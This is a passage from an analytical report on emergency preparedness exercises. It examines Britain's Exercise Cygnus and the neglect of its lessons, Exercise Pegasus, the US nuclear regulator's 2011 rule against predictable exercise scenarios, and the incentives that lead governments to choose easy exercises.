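Exercise Cygnus was much larger. It ran from 18 to 20 October 2016 and involved more than 950 people, according to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the published version of the exercise report. They came from 13 government departments, the health services, the devolved administrations of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which are partnerships of local public services that plan for emergencies. Most participants worked from their usual offices. The exercise centred on four simulated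 meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee, and ministers chaired two of them.

In the scenario, "swan flu" was in its seventh week and could infect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. The government had ordered a vaccine, but it had not arrived.

Having real ministers take part exposed a problem that a deputy reading from a script would probably not have. Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, recalled that officials asked him to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country to save more lives overall. He refused. Officials then developed new protocols for making such decisions, partly because Hunt thought a health secretary was usually the wrong person to make them.

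The report concluded that British plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It had four main findings and 22 detailed lessons. Nobody had an overview of all the pandemic plans, and some bodies named in the 2011 national strategy no longer existed. The government needed emergency legislation, and it did not understand how the public would react to measures such as mass burials. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that care providers could take them.

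The health bodies had held a preparatory tabletop exercise in August, and most of the eight forums had revised and rehearsed their plans in the months before the main exercise. Serious faults after so much preparation were strong evidence of trouble. The public messages were less candid than the report. While the exercise was exposing these gaps, the public was told in one simulated message that the country was well prepared for swan flu and had "robust plans in place".

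Cygnus began in week seven of its imagined pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the virus from spreading at the outset, which would matter most in early 2020. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums took part. No British exercise before 2020 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had considered Alice and Cygnus together. Participants in Alice had discussed quarantine for a small outbreak, and Cygnus was based on a huge one, but nobody asked how the country might slow a new disease on that scale.

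The Cygnus report was finished by July 2017. Its distribution list included every local resilience forum, yet the Local Government Association obtained it only in 2020, through another body's legal proceedings. Private care home providers, whose beds the hospital plans relied on, could not learn from it either. The government published it on 20 October 2020, four years after the exercise ended. In a parliamentary answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament, a minister explained that the government did not routinely publish exercise reports and had feared that publication might harm the pandemic response.

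### From acceptance to completion

In February 2017, a ministerial subcommittee on emergencies, chaired by Prime Minister Theresa May, approved a programme of work, but the minutes do not mention the report's central conclusion that the country's plans were inadequate. The subcommittee also went beyond the report's 22 lessons. It wanted officials to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, to plan for different kinds of pandemic, and to examine more radical ways of controlling transmission. Officials left all three out of the work plan they drew up two months later.

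**Ownership** went to a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which the Cabinet Office and the health department chaired jointly. Individual lessons also had owners, and some had many. For example, seven departments shared the lesson on managing excess deaths.

Everything was originally due by early 2018. In April that year, two ministers reported that a lot had been done but more remained, and promised another update in early 2019.

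Resources were short from the start. In August 2017, Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, warned that the health department had not committed enough to the programme. The government then began Operation Yellowhammer, its contingency planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. At the board's meeting in November 2018, the chair reminded members that giving some work priority should not mean neglecting the rest. The board did not meet again for a year. In January 2019, Hammond's unit paused everything except preparations for leaving without a deal and a few essential activities.

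Nobody senior was well placed to notice that the recommendations were not being carried out. The ministerial subcommittee that had ordered the work did not meet after February 2017. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

How many of the lessons were completed is harder to judge than the usual headline figure suggests. In June 2020, officials reviewed all 22 lessons in a document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published. They counted eight as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress, leaving 14 incomplete. The document also describes what each label meant in practice.

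| Lesson from Cygnus | Main owners | Status in June 2020 | What existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to treat when hospitals are full | NHS England, health department | Complete | Unpublished briefing papers, with guidance for hospitals to follow when needed |
| Strategy for antiviral drugs | Public Health England, NHS England, health department | Ongoing | A stockpile and plans under regular review |
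| Messages to the public | Cabinet Office, health department | Paused | A draft strategy from May 2018 |
| Expanding social care | Health department | Partly done, then paused | A policy paper on extra capacity and a draft strategy for community care |
| Managing excess deaths | Seven departments | Ongoing | A draft framework |
| Working with volunteers | Cabinet Office, culture department | Complete | A new national charity and closer coordination |

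"Complete" could mean that someone had written an internal paper, and "ongoing" could describe a drug stockpile that was ready for use, so the count of 14 overstates the neglect in some places and understates it in others. The count also came several months into the pandemic, and officials marked the lesson on regular meetings of the four nations' health ministers as complete partly because those meetings were by then taking place.

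Social care is the clearest failure among the 22 recommendations. Officials finished a policy paper on extra capacity and, by February 2019, had sent out a draft strategy for community care. The health department then moved the staff to preparations for leaving the European Union. Guidance for care providers was due in the second year of the work but was still outstanding when the pandemic began.

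Ministers gave the public a more favourable account. Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Cygnus* (2020) records a House of Lords question of 9 June 2020, according to which Hancock had said in May that officials had assured him all the recommendations had been implemented. The head of Care England, which represents care providers, disagreed. The minister answering for the government said that it had accepted all the recommendations and "taken on board" their content (Parallel Parliament, 2020). In November, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* stated that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward". These later statements were compatible with the officials' own review, since a recommendation can be accepted, taken on board and taken forward without being completed, but the claim attributed to Hancock contradicted it.

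### Why the work stalled

Some of the work did prove useful. The emergency bill that officials drafted after Cygnus became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. The prison service had reviewed its preparations and used the resulting plans in the first months of the pandemic.

Several witnesses blamed the delays on Yellowhammer. Moving staff to it was understandable, because leaving the EU, with or without a deal, had a date, unlike a pandemic. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, argued that the planning had even made the country "match fit" for COVID-19. He said the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy, built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about supply chains.

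Hallett accepted that there were benefits but concluded that the Cygnus work would have missed its deadline anyway. Hammond's warning in August 2017 supports this, since it came well before Yellowhammer took over her unit's work. A Cabinet Office official also counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced the department to rearrange its priorities. If follow-up work stops whenever another emergency begins, few of an exercise's recommendations will be carried out.

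For comparison, Scotland had eight of the 22 recommendations outstanding when the pandemic struck, although its preparedness board had also gone months without meeting. The two counts come from different dates and officials, so they do not prove that Scotland did better.

Hallett also blamed bureaucracy, staff turnover and possibly secrecy. In her view, governments had concentrated on holding exercises and producing reports, which "became an end in themselves". That is close to a definition of ritualization, but it fits the follow-up better than Cygnus itself. Ministers took part in the exercise, and it could still expose serious faults, which its report described bluntly. The government was poor at correcting them.

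### What the missing quarantine work changed

The inquiry established that nobody completed Alice's comparison of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department also had a project on how East Asian countries used quarantine, but put it on hold in a "workload prioritisation exercise" and never resumed it. Wormald accepted that by 2020 there had been no debate about isolating large numbers of people in a pandemic. Officials had to work out a policy during the emergency and build mass testing and contact tracing from scratch.

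What the comparison would have changed is much less certain. In September 2020, the health department concluded that understanding the Asian response earlier "might" have helped it start building testing systems sooner. Mark Lloyd, chief executive of the Local Government Association, said that councils would have planned differently if they had known quarantine could be important. Both made these judgements after they knew which kind of disease had arrived.

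In 2016, officials would have been writing about an outbreak with 50 cases. Public Health England regarded a few hundred cases as "large scale", so a competent paper might have proposed only hotel rooms for a few hundred people. South Korea went much further after its MERS outbreak, adding hospital beds and organising public and private laboratories so that they could expand testing quickly. Britain would have needed money and political support to do the same, when its hospitals were already full every winter.

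Hallett also concluded that the country would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its past exercises and had a better system for running them. That is plausible for the recommendations as a whole, though no single one would necessarily have changed the course of the pandemic. Finishing the work on quarantine would at least have given officials a starting point in January 2020.

### Proposals for exercises, publication and scrutiny

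Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to repeated waves over several years. She also wanted a red team, a group of outsiders who look for weaknesses in a plan, to challenge the design of exercises. The team should include people with no expertise in the subject, because they are less likely to share the experts' assumptions. This would give officials less control over which of their own weaknesses an exercise examines.

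She recommended that each government publish a report within three months of an exercise, and within six months an action plan stating who will do what. An online archive should hold both so that new officials can find them. But governments could withhold material on national security grounds, the reason Public Health England reportedly gave for keeping Alice secret.

The inquiry recommended that each government report to its legislature at least every three years on the risks it faces, the recommendations it has accepted or rejected, and its progress. It also proposed an independent statutory body for preparedness and response, according to REHIS, Scotland's environmental health institute. The recommendations on exercises and publication do not require anyone to retest whether a particular fault has been fixed, though an exercise every three years would be a good opportunity to do so.

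The governments had six months to respond, and Hallett had their responses by 17 January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. The British government committed to holding a national pandemic exercise that year and to communicating the findings as the inquiry had recommended. In an update that June, the UK Government (2025) marked the recommendation on reports to legislatures as closed, less than a year after Hallett made it. Closing it so soon is odd because the recommendation was for reports every three years, and neither one report nor a promise of more can show that the practice will last.

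Guidance for exercise organisers has also improved. The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) tells them to record lessons and either make the improvements or track the effort to do so. It warns that an exercise demonstrating a perfect plan probably wasted a chance to test something else, and it strongly encourages ministers to take part in national exercises. But departments are not required to follow the guidance.

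### Exercise Pegasus

The promised exercise, Pegasus, took place in autumn 2025. The government called it the largest pandemic simulation in British history and planned to involve every department, the devolved governments and representatives of local resilience forums, according to a September statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). Organisers had first run a tabletop exercise, Solaris, with 17 of the forums, more than twice as many as took part in Cygnus. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported that the forums complained of inconsistent guidance and stretched resources, and that the organisers planned to use their feedback in designing Pegasus.

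The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to the government's November statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The three main exercise days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered the virus's emergence, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the damage.

This corrected two weaknesses of Cygnus, because participants faced something other than influenza and started at the beginning of the outbreak. But anyone who read the published schedule knew that containment would fail, since the third day was about living with the consequences. The exercise would have been a harder test if participants had not known whether their decisions in the second phase could end the outbreak.

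The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in 2026, already draws on early findings from Pegasus. It replaces the 2011 influenza strategy, which the 2017 Cygnus report had suggested reviewing. Under the new strategy, the government plans to draft a bill covering all types of pandemic and to support better services for mass testing and contact tracing, as National Health Executive reported. These plans address gaps that Hallett had identified, though the government has given itself until 2030 to build up its capabilities.

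One of the main requests in the Cygnus report, for a single document explaining which organisation does what in a pandemic, is still only partly met. The UK Government says the 2026 strategy is not a response plan and does not set out operational roles. According to Marsh's paper for NHS England's board, *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, a separate response plan was being prepared before Pegasus.

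The full Pegasus report is running late by the inquiry's three-month standard. Live participation ended on 5 November 2025, which made the report due by early February 2026. In January, a minister told the House of Lords that a fourth phase, on recovery, would take place that summer, with the report to follow in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If the three months are counted from the end of the recovery phase, a winter report could be roughly on time, but departments would have waited a year for a full public account of what went wrong in the first three phases. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the recovery phase took place or the report has appeared.

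## The United States: a rule against predictable nuclear exercises

The British exercises exposed serious faults that officials then failed to correct, whereas at American nuclear power plants the problem was the exercises themselves. Each plant must rehearse its emergency plan every two years while federal evaluators watch, and by the mid-2000s the rehearsals had become so alike that regular participants could guess how they would end. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, acknowledged this publicly and changed its regulations in 2011 to prevent it.

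### How the old scenarios ran

The NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011), which contains the new rule and the agency's reasons for it, describes how exercises typically ran before. They began with a loss of reactor coolant or a ruptured steam generator tube. The plant then moved up one at a time through the four classes American plants use for emergencies: "notification of unusual event", "alert", "site area emergency" and "general emergency". Its emergency team tried to bring the accident under control, but the scenario prevented them from succeeding before radioactive material escaped. The release began after the plant had declared a general emergency and stopped before the exercise ended.

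The NRC found these features in almost all of the exercises held every two years. It also thought the simulated accidents were unrealistic, because events followed each other at an improbable pace and the containment (the structure meant to hold radioactive material in) usually failed on and off in an unlikely way.

Grading helped make the exercises predictable, though it should have kept them demanding. This could happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Plant operators write their own scenarios with state and local agencies, and after many graded exercises they knew what the evaluators expected. The evaluators had to see people classify the accident, warn the authorities, estimate radiation doses and recommend how to protect the public. A large radioactive release late in the exercise gave everyone something to do. If the scenario had let the plant's engineers fix the problem in the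 first hour, county officials would have had nothing to demonstrate.

### What participants learned from them

An official who has been through five such exercises has seen an alert lead to a large release five times. Preparing an evacuation as soon as the sixth alert comes is natural, and in the exercise it looks like competence. Repair crews learn that nothing they do will prevent the release.

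The NRC (2012) reported that plant staff and state and local officials had become so used to evacuation scenarios that they made decisions long before the information supported them. In a real accident, this could expose people to the dangers of a hurried evacuation when they would have been safer at home. In a 2006 instruction to their staff, the NRC's commissioners used the term "negative training", which means practice that teaches the wrong habits.

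The evidence for this habit comes from the NRC's own observations. The agency was more cautious in the text of the rule, writing only that the scenarios "may precondition responders". But it is well established that the scenarios were much alike, since the NRC had inspected the exercises for years and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in a programme it oversaw.

### A reform that began with terrorism

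The NRC came to the problem of predictable exercises indirectly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it reviewed emergency planning at the country's 104 commercial reactors and concluded that the exercises had not prepared anyone for an armed attack. In one, staff might have to shelter from gunfire, work around fires and locked doors, and treat many wounded colleagues. The emergency team might be unable to reach its usual rooms on site.

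In June 2006, while this review was under way, the commissioners told staff to work with the Department of Homeland Security on scenarios that participants could not anticipate. The simulated radioactive releases were to range from little or none to large. Staff added this instruction to their planned requirement for attack exercises because the two subjects were closely related.

By then, every plant operator had promised to include attacks in its drills. The NRC still wanted a rule because it could not enforce a voluntary promise. It proposed one in May 2009, issued the final version in November 2011, and gave plants until the end of 2015 to hold their first attack exercise. That deadline came more than nine years after the commissioners' instruction.

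### What the rule requires

Appendix E to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations sets the exercise requirements. The broadest requires scenarios that give reasonable assurance that "anticipatory responses will not result from preconditioning of participants". It also lists five elements that each plant must include at some point in every eight-year exercise cycle.

| Required element | How it departs from the old pattern |
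|---|---|
| An attack on the plant | The emergency does not start with an equipment failure |
| No release, or one too small to require protecting the public | Preparing an evacuation early is a mistake |
| A start at, or a rapid jump to, one of the two highest classes | The plant does not move up one class at a time |
| Use of the plant's strategies for losing large areas to fire or explosion | Staff cannot rely on their normal equipment |
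| Outside help working with the plant's own team | The plant's team does not work alone |

In 2009, the NRC's commissioners asked for a defined exercise cycle and a clear account of what each plant must demonstrate during it. Plants must also record what each scenario contained, so an inspector can check whether they have covered everything required.

A plant holds an exercise every two years, or four per cycle. It could cover the list in two of them and follow the old script in the other two. One exercise could combine an attack, a rapid escalation, a large fire and outside help, and another could leave out the release. An official who always expected a large release could still be right three times out of four. A participant who kept track could also work out, before the last exercise of the cycle, which elements the plant still had to cover.

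The broad duty to avoid preconditioning is supposed to close this gap. Under it, an inspector could object to two old-fashioned scenarios even if the plant had completed the list. But the duty is harder to enforce than the list, because inspectors can only guess what participants expect, whereas they can see what a scenario contains.

Plants must send each scenario to the NRC at least 60 days before the exercise to allow such objections. The agency returns any comments at least 30 days before the exercise, but does not formally approve the scenario. Its inspection procedure appears to allow 10 to 12 hours for each review, which is enough to recognise a familiar scenario but probably not to check a whole day's simulated reactor readings.

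A plant may also have to repeat an exercise because the scenario was too easy, even if the plant made no mistakes. The old rule required a repeat if the exercise left the NRC without reasonable assurance that the authorities could protect the public. The 2011 rule also requires one if the exercise did not allow the NRC to determine whether the emergency team had kept its key skills. The agency explained that some past exercises had used "simplistic scenarios" that could not show this. None of the international programmes described so far is known to have a comparable rule.

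Appendix E also requires plants to hold drills between the main exercises. Instructors may help during these drills, and the operating staff can solve the problem themselves. This partly separates training from testing and gives repair crews some experience of succeeding.

### How FEMA judges the response outside the plant

The NRC inspects the plant's own response. States, counties and towns are responsible for sirens, roadblocks and shelters in the surrounding area. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judges how well they do, and it reviews and approves their plans under its regulation *44 CFR Part 350*.

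FEMA's programme manual divides poor performance into two classes. A Level 1 finding could lead FEMA to conclude that local authorities cannot adequately protect people near the plant. A Level 2 finding would not, by itself, endanger the public. Authorities have 120 days to correct a Level 1 finding, which can involve a remedial exercise, and must correct a Level 2 finding by the next exercise, held every two years. FEMA's after-action reports are public and list findings by jurisdiction, so residents can look up how their county performed.

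FEMA's regulation, as posted by CustomsMobile, requires states to show they have corrected the weaknesses by amending their plans or taking other measures, such as remedial exercises. A FEMA regional administrator then certifies the corrections to a more senior official. This is close to verified closure, especially when the state has to repeat the failed task. But the wording may let a state close some weaknesses just by rewriting its plan.

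A serious finding can affect the plant's licence. Under an agreement between the two agencies, also posted by CustomsMobile, the NRC considers FEMA's findings together with its own when it decides on enforcement, which can include fines, orders and shutting down the reactor. If the NRC finds no reasonable assurance that the authorities can protect the public, and the problems aren't corrected within four months, its regulations require the commissioners to decide whether to shut the reactor down or take other action. A site's first reactor also can't get a full-power licence unless the plant and its neighbours have held a full exercise in the previous two years.

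The penalty falls on the plant's owner even when a county made the mistake. The owner cannot give orders to a sheriff, but it has a strong financial reason to help the county prepare. Neither the IAEA nor WHO has comparable leverage over a government. But an evaluator might hesitate to record a finding that could close a plant, and planners may have more reason to write scenarios that everyone can pass.

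### Whether the rule worked is unclear

The NRC predicted in 2011 that the new scenarios would make plants better at protecting the public and reverse any trend towards preconditioning. It is unclear whether they did. Records of past scenarios can show whether plants included the required elements, but not whether officials still make decisions too early.

The exercises without a significant release would provide the best evidence. Evaluators could count how often officials recommended an evacuation before the data supported it, and see whether this became rarer. Each plant's first cycle began in the year of its first attack exercise, so even a plant that waited until 2015 should have completed a cycle by the end of 2022. FEMA's and the NRC's reports on these exercises should contain much of the information needed to compare them.

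A simple count of faults would be less useful, since harder scenarios should have raised it at first even if people were learning.

Performance in real emergencies is another possible measure. Between 2000 and 2009, the NRC identified 13 real events in which a plant declared an emergency too late or not at all, the opposite mistake from that of the officials who ordered evacuations too early in exercises. A similar count for the years since 2011 would be useful, but it could not isolate the effect of the scenarios because the same rule also required plants to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes.

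The NRC could publish such comparisons in the annual update on the emergency preparedness programme that its staff send to the commissioners, which already serves partly as a self-assessment. An outside audit would be more convincing than the staff's assessment of their own work.

### Objections about cost and burden

Plant operators have long wanted fewer graded exercises. In 1992, the Virginia Electric Power Company petitioned the NRC to require an exercise at each site every two years instead of every year, and the NRC later adopted the two-year interval.

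The NRC's 2009 proposal drew 687 comments, and the agency made several concessions. It had proposed a six-year cycle with a minimum frequency for attack exercises. Commenters objected that fitting so many requirements into so few exercises would leave little room to vary the scenarios. This was a good argument, because six years would have allowed only three exercises, and a long list of compulsory elements could have produced a new standard script. The NRC extended the cycle to eight years and dropped the minimum frequency. The disadvantage is that responders may now practise for an attack only once in eight years, and many will have changed jobs by the next exercise of that kind.

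States with several plants complained that, under the original proposal, each plant would have started its new cycle with an attack exercise, so the same state officials would have had to take part in one after another. The NRC gave plants until the end of 2015 to hold the first one and let states rotate their full participation among the plants. It rejected a suggestion to evaluate the response to attacks during the security drills in which mock attackers test a plant's guards, because those drills involve secret information and the emergency team does a different job from the guards.

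In 2012, a spokesman for the majority owner of Iowa's Duane Arnold plant told The Gazette little more than that the company planned to comply with the rule. The newspaper also reported that the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, defended the decision not to wait for lessons from the Fukushima accident. The rule came out eight months after that accident, and its list of scenario elements did not include simultaneous accidents at several reactors, like those at Fukushima.

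### The exercises are still announced and scripted

The rule made the events of an exercise less predictable, but not its date. The NRC publishes its *Emergency Exercise Schedule* online, so participants can arrange their shifts and reread their procedures beforehand. Under the NRC's inspection procedure, it is generally unacceptable to put participants in position before the exercise begins, though there are exceptions for complex scenarios.

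Some notice is hard to avoid when an exercise involves a plant, several counties, a state and federal evaluators. Smaller unannounced drills could test whether people respond when called, and the large exercise could focus on what they decide once they arrive. But the plant operator still writes the scenario for the large exercise, and the NRC's review is the main protection against a scenario that avoids the operator's weaknesses.

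### Looser rules since 2023

In 2023, the NRC introduced an alternative set of emergency rules for small reactors and other new types. The rules are performance-based, meaning they specify the results a plant must achieve and leave more of the method to the operator. These plants must still demonstrate an effective response in drills and exercises, according to the Federal Register's *emergency preparedness for small modular reactors and other new technologies* (2023). The rules excluded large reactors of the usual American type.

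In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed removing that limit by making performance-based emergency planning available to every type of reactor. The proposal followed President Trump's May 2025 order for a complete overhaul of the agency's regulations. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let operators choose between the performance-based rules and Appendix E, which contains the eight-year cycle and the duty to avoid preconditioning. A performance-based approach could suit exercises well, since it should focus attention on whether people protected the public rather than whether they followed each step. If a plant switched, how varied its scenarios remained would depend on what the new rules required and how strictly inspectors applied them.

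Some of the proposed cuts are easy to defend, and one would end a ritual. Plants would no longer have to test their communication links with the NRC's regional operations centres every month, because those centres are normally unstaffed until an emergency escalates. Plants would still test their link with the NRC's headquarters.

A change to the approval process could matter more for exercises. An operator now needs the NRC's permission for any change that would make its emergency plan less effective. The proposal would limit this requirement to the most safety-critical parts of the plan, which it lists as classifying an emergency, notifying the authorities, assessing the accident, protecting the public, and providing enough staff and facilities. Exercises are not on the list, so an operator could weaken the exercise section of its plan without permission, as long as the plan still met the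 regulations.

In March 2026, the NRC said it was on target to have its new rules ready by the 23 November deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). But in late October it had only just completed the first major change to its reactor regulations under the president's order, and that was a different rule from the one proposed in July (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026). As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the July proposal has become final.

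## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The tables below compare six sets of exercises. In the second table, "unknown" means that public information does not settle the matter either way.

| Programme | Who writes the scenario | Announced? | Who evaluates | What is public | Who checks corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA oil-sharing tests, 1976–92 | Members and Secretariat, by negotiation | Yes | Secretariat, and GAO for the American part | GAO's reports, little from the IEA | Member governments, and GAO for the American part |
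| IEA exercises since 2002 | Secretariat, guided by members and industry | Yes, for the Paris part | Secretariat, with a participant survey | Attendance, press releases | Unknown |
| IAEA ConvEx-3 | Mostly the host's plant operator and regulator | Yes | IAEA, from participants' feedback | Turnout, general descriptions | Unknown |
| WHO-supported national exercises | National team, with WHO's help | Usually, since most are meetings | The same national team | Whatever the government releases | WHO country offices, since 2023 |
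| British pandemic exercises, 2016 | Central government bodies | Yes | The organisers | Full reports, but only from 2020 | A government board, then a public inquiry |
| American nuclear plant exercises | Plant operator, with state and local agencies | Yes | NRC and FEMA | FEMA's findings for each jurisdiction | NRC and FEMA |

| Programme | Token or falling participation | Awkward questions avoided | Results kept private | Recommendations not carried out |
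|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA oil-sharing tests | Documented for the United States in 1985 | Documented in 1985, partly reversed in 1988 | Documented | Documented in part |
| IEA exercises since 2002 | Unknown | Unknown | Documented | Unknown |
| IAEA ConvEx-3 | Turnout roughly level, effort mostly unknown | Documented in part | Documented | Unknown |
| WHO-supported national exercises | Unknown | Documented in part | Documented | Unknown |
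| British pandemic exercises | Absent among ministers, but few local bodies took part | Documented in part | Documented until 2020 | Documented |
| American nuclear plant exercises | Unknown | Documented before 2011, unknown since | Absent | Unknown |

In all six cases, the organisations whose weaknesses an exercise might expose help design it, and participants generally know the date in advance. These habits also occur elsewhere. *Emergency planning and management in health care* (2013) describes health service exercises that tend to rehearse well-anticipated events that go to plan, and that are meant to cover every function in the time available.

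Unfulfilled recommendations are documented for only two programmes, the two in which an outsider could read internal papers. GAO had that access for the American part of the oil tests, and Hallett's inquiry had similar access in Britain. These two programmes may look worse than the others only because somebody investigated them properly. Copper and colleagues could not obtain most of the reports on the WHO-supported exercises.

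The programmes also went wrong at different stages. IEA members removed the hardest questions before the fifth test began, while American plants faced strict evaluators but kept rehearsing the same accident. Britain ran a demanding exercise, Cygnus, and then failed to act on it. A less predictable scenario would have improved the American exercises, but it would not have helped Britain finish the work that remained after Cygnus.

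### Why a state may prefer an easy exercise

When an exercise exposes a fault, the participant responsible is embarrassed at once. Any benefit comes later, because it depends on somebody fixing the fault and on an emergency in which the fault would have mattered. Much of that benefit also goes to other countries. According to *Lessons We Don't Learn*, for which Donahue and Tuohy brought together eleven senior American incident managers, this embarrassment deters people from taking part in exercises. One of the managers said that people stay away because they are afraid of being tested, making mistakes and looking foolish.

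An invented example shows how this can affect the choice of scenario. One state in a ten-member standby regime can choose an easy or a hard scenario for its own exercise. There is a 40 percent chance that the state's emergency office has a serious fault. If it does, the hard scenario has a 90 percent chance of exposing the fault, and the easy one has a 10 percent chance.

The state loses 10 points from embarrassment if the fault is exposed. If nobody finds the fault, an emergency has a 5 percent chance of revealing it and causing 1,000 points of damage, spread evenly across the ten members. We assume for now that the state always fixes a fault once an exercise has exposed it. Exposing the fault is then worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 points to the whole group, but only 5 to the state itself.

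| | Hard scenario | Easy scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposing a fault | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Value to the state | 0.36 × (5 − 10) = −1.8 | 0.04 × (5 − 10) = −0.2 |
| Value to all ten members | 0.36 × (50 − 10) = 14.4 | 0.04 × (50 − 10) = 1.6 |

The state chooses the easy scenario, although the hard one is worth nine times as much to the group.

If the other nine members write the scenario, they choose the hard one, because they gain 45 points from each exposed fault and suffer none of the embarrassment. But if the exercise is voluntary, the state can stay at home. If attending earns it 1 point of goodwill, it would attend an easy exercise, for a total of 0.8 points, but not a hard one, which would leave it at −0.8. Taking scenario-writing away from participants may therefore just replace easy scenarios with absences, unless attendance is compulsory or absence carries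 a penalty.

Changing who sees the result can also shift the choice. If only an evaluator and the officials responsible for repairs learn about the fault, the embarrassment might fall from 10 points to 3. Each exposed fault is then worth 5 − 3 = 2 points to the state, which now prefers the hard scenario. However, privacy may also make repairs less likely. If the state fixes only half of the exposed faults, its expected benefit falls to 2.5 points, less than the embarrassment, and it goes back to the easy scenario. With these numbers, the state prefers the hard scenario whenever

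5 × (chance that the fault gets fixed) > embarrassment.

With 3 points of embarrassment, the chance of a repair has to exceed 60 percent.

A hard private exercise can still benefit the group. Even if the state fixes only half of the faults, the exercise is worth 0.36 × (25 − 3) ≈ 7.9 points to the ten members together. That is about half the value of a hard public exercise but five times the value of an easy public one. An easy private exercise is worth less than 1 point to the group.

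Publicity can also favour hard scenarios, as long as readers can tell how hard they were. If outsiders mark a state down by 2 points for setting itself an easy test, it loses 2.2 points by holding an easy public exercise and 1.8 by holding a hard one. The NRC's rule that a plant may have to repeat an overly simple exercise has a similar effect.

The example leaves out a lot, including that a state is not a single decision-maker. An official who would be embarrassed this spring may have left long before the emergency, which makes the easy scenario even more attractive to that official. But some governments gain by revealing weaknesses, for instance because donors may pay to correct them. The managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study also complained that officials who report only successes leave their agencies without the resources to fix problems.

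### What confidentiality buys and what it costs

The managers in *Lessons We Don't Learn* said fear of blame led agencies to censor their reports, removing the detail that would have made the lessons useful. The IEA's experience suggests that exposing poor performance can also weaken the next exercise. After other members criticised the American performance in the fourth oil test, the United States worked to keep policy questions out of the fifth. By contrast, British officials wrote bluntly about the country's weaknesses in the Cygnus report, which the government would not normally have published.

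But secrecy also removed outside pressure to finish the work after Cygnus. Public attention can greatly speed up change, as Donahue and Tuohy's managers observed about the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School. Within 18 months, every police tactical team in the United States had changed its procedure for dealing with an active gunman. The managers credited frightened parents, a police department that admitted it had handled the attack badly, and the rapid distribution of the new procedure. Rapid intervention teams for firefighters took five years and many deaths to establish, although many in the field already knew they were necessary.

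The Columbine massacre frightened parents into demanding reform, but few exercise reports will do the same. Publishing a report can create pressure, but only if people read it and care about the findings.

Aviation has a way to use findings while keeping some details confidential. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can voluntarily report unsafe incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) run together. The reports are confidential, and the FAA has promised not to use them in enforcement against the people who sent them. NASA publishes versions without the identifying details.

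Donahue and Tuohy proposed a similar system for emergency responders that would legally protect reports from freedom of information requests and limit their use in lawsuits. This would probably make reports franker, but such a broad exemption could also have blocked the request that got the Exercise Alice report released.

Anonymity is also harder to preserve in an international exercise than in aviation. There are thousands of pilots, so removing a name usually hides who made the mistake. Only one country hosts a ConvEx-3, and only a few send field teams, so readers could often guess which government a report described.

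One alternative is to publish only totals. The IAEA did this when it reported that 42 percent of contact points had confirmed a test message, without naming those that had not. The figure showed outsiders that there was a problem and was of little use to anyone planning an attack. But it put no particular government under pressure, since each could assume that the others were to blame.

The American nuclear programme goes further, with FEMA naming the jurisdictions that performed badly. Details of the plants' security drills stay secret, which is good evidence that a programme can publish its failures without publishing its security plans. However, the NRC can compel plants to take part, while an international agency that depends on voluntary participation might lose members if it copied FEMA. It would help to know how often participants correct faults under public and confidential reporting,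 because the case for confidentiality depends heavily on this.

### Innocent explanations for a quiet programme

A programme can repeat itself and find few faults without having decayed. People learn procedures through repetition, and a scenario that bores its organisers may be new to most participants. The managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study said that the same agencies often return to exercises but send different people. Many responders also miss exercises because of shift work. People who attend only once have no chance to correct their mistakes, so they may need more repetition.

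Organisers could tell useful practice from preconditioning by recording how many exercises each participant has attended and then changing one important event without warning. If repeated exercises have helped people learn to respond well, experienced participants should handle the change at least as well as newcomers. If they have learned only the script, they should do better than newcomers in the usual version but lose that advantage, or do worse, when the script changes.

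Real emergencies can also serve the same purpose as exercises. Nigeria has outbreaks of Lassa fever, a viral disease, every year, and officials review their response afterwards. *A conceptual learning analysis of paired after action and intra action reviews* (2024) matched challenges and recommendations from the 2016–17 review with improvements recorded as implemented in the following year's report. The yearly outbreaks may have encouraged officials to act. These improvements are encouraging, but the evidence for them comes from the reviews themselves.

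But frequent emergencies don't guarantee learning. In *Organisational learning from the public health response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024), an interview study of a public health organisation, staff complained that the organisation had not acted on problems from earlier incidents such as Ebola. One manager said that the lesson about staff shortages had come out of every response "but was never really addressed".

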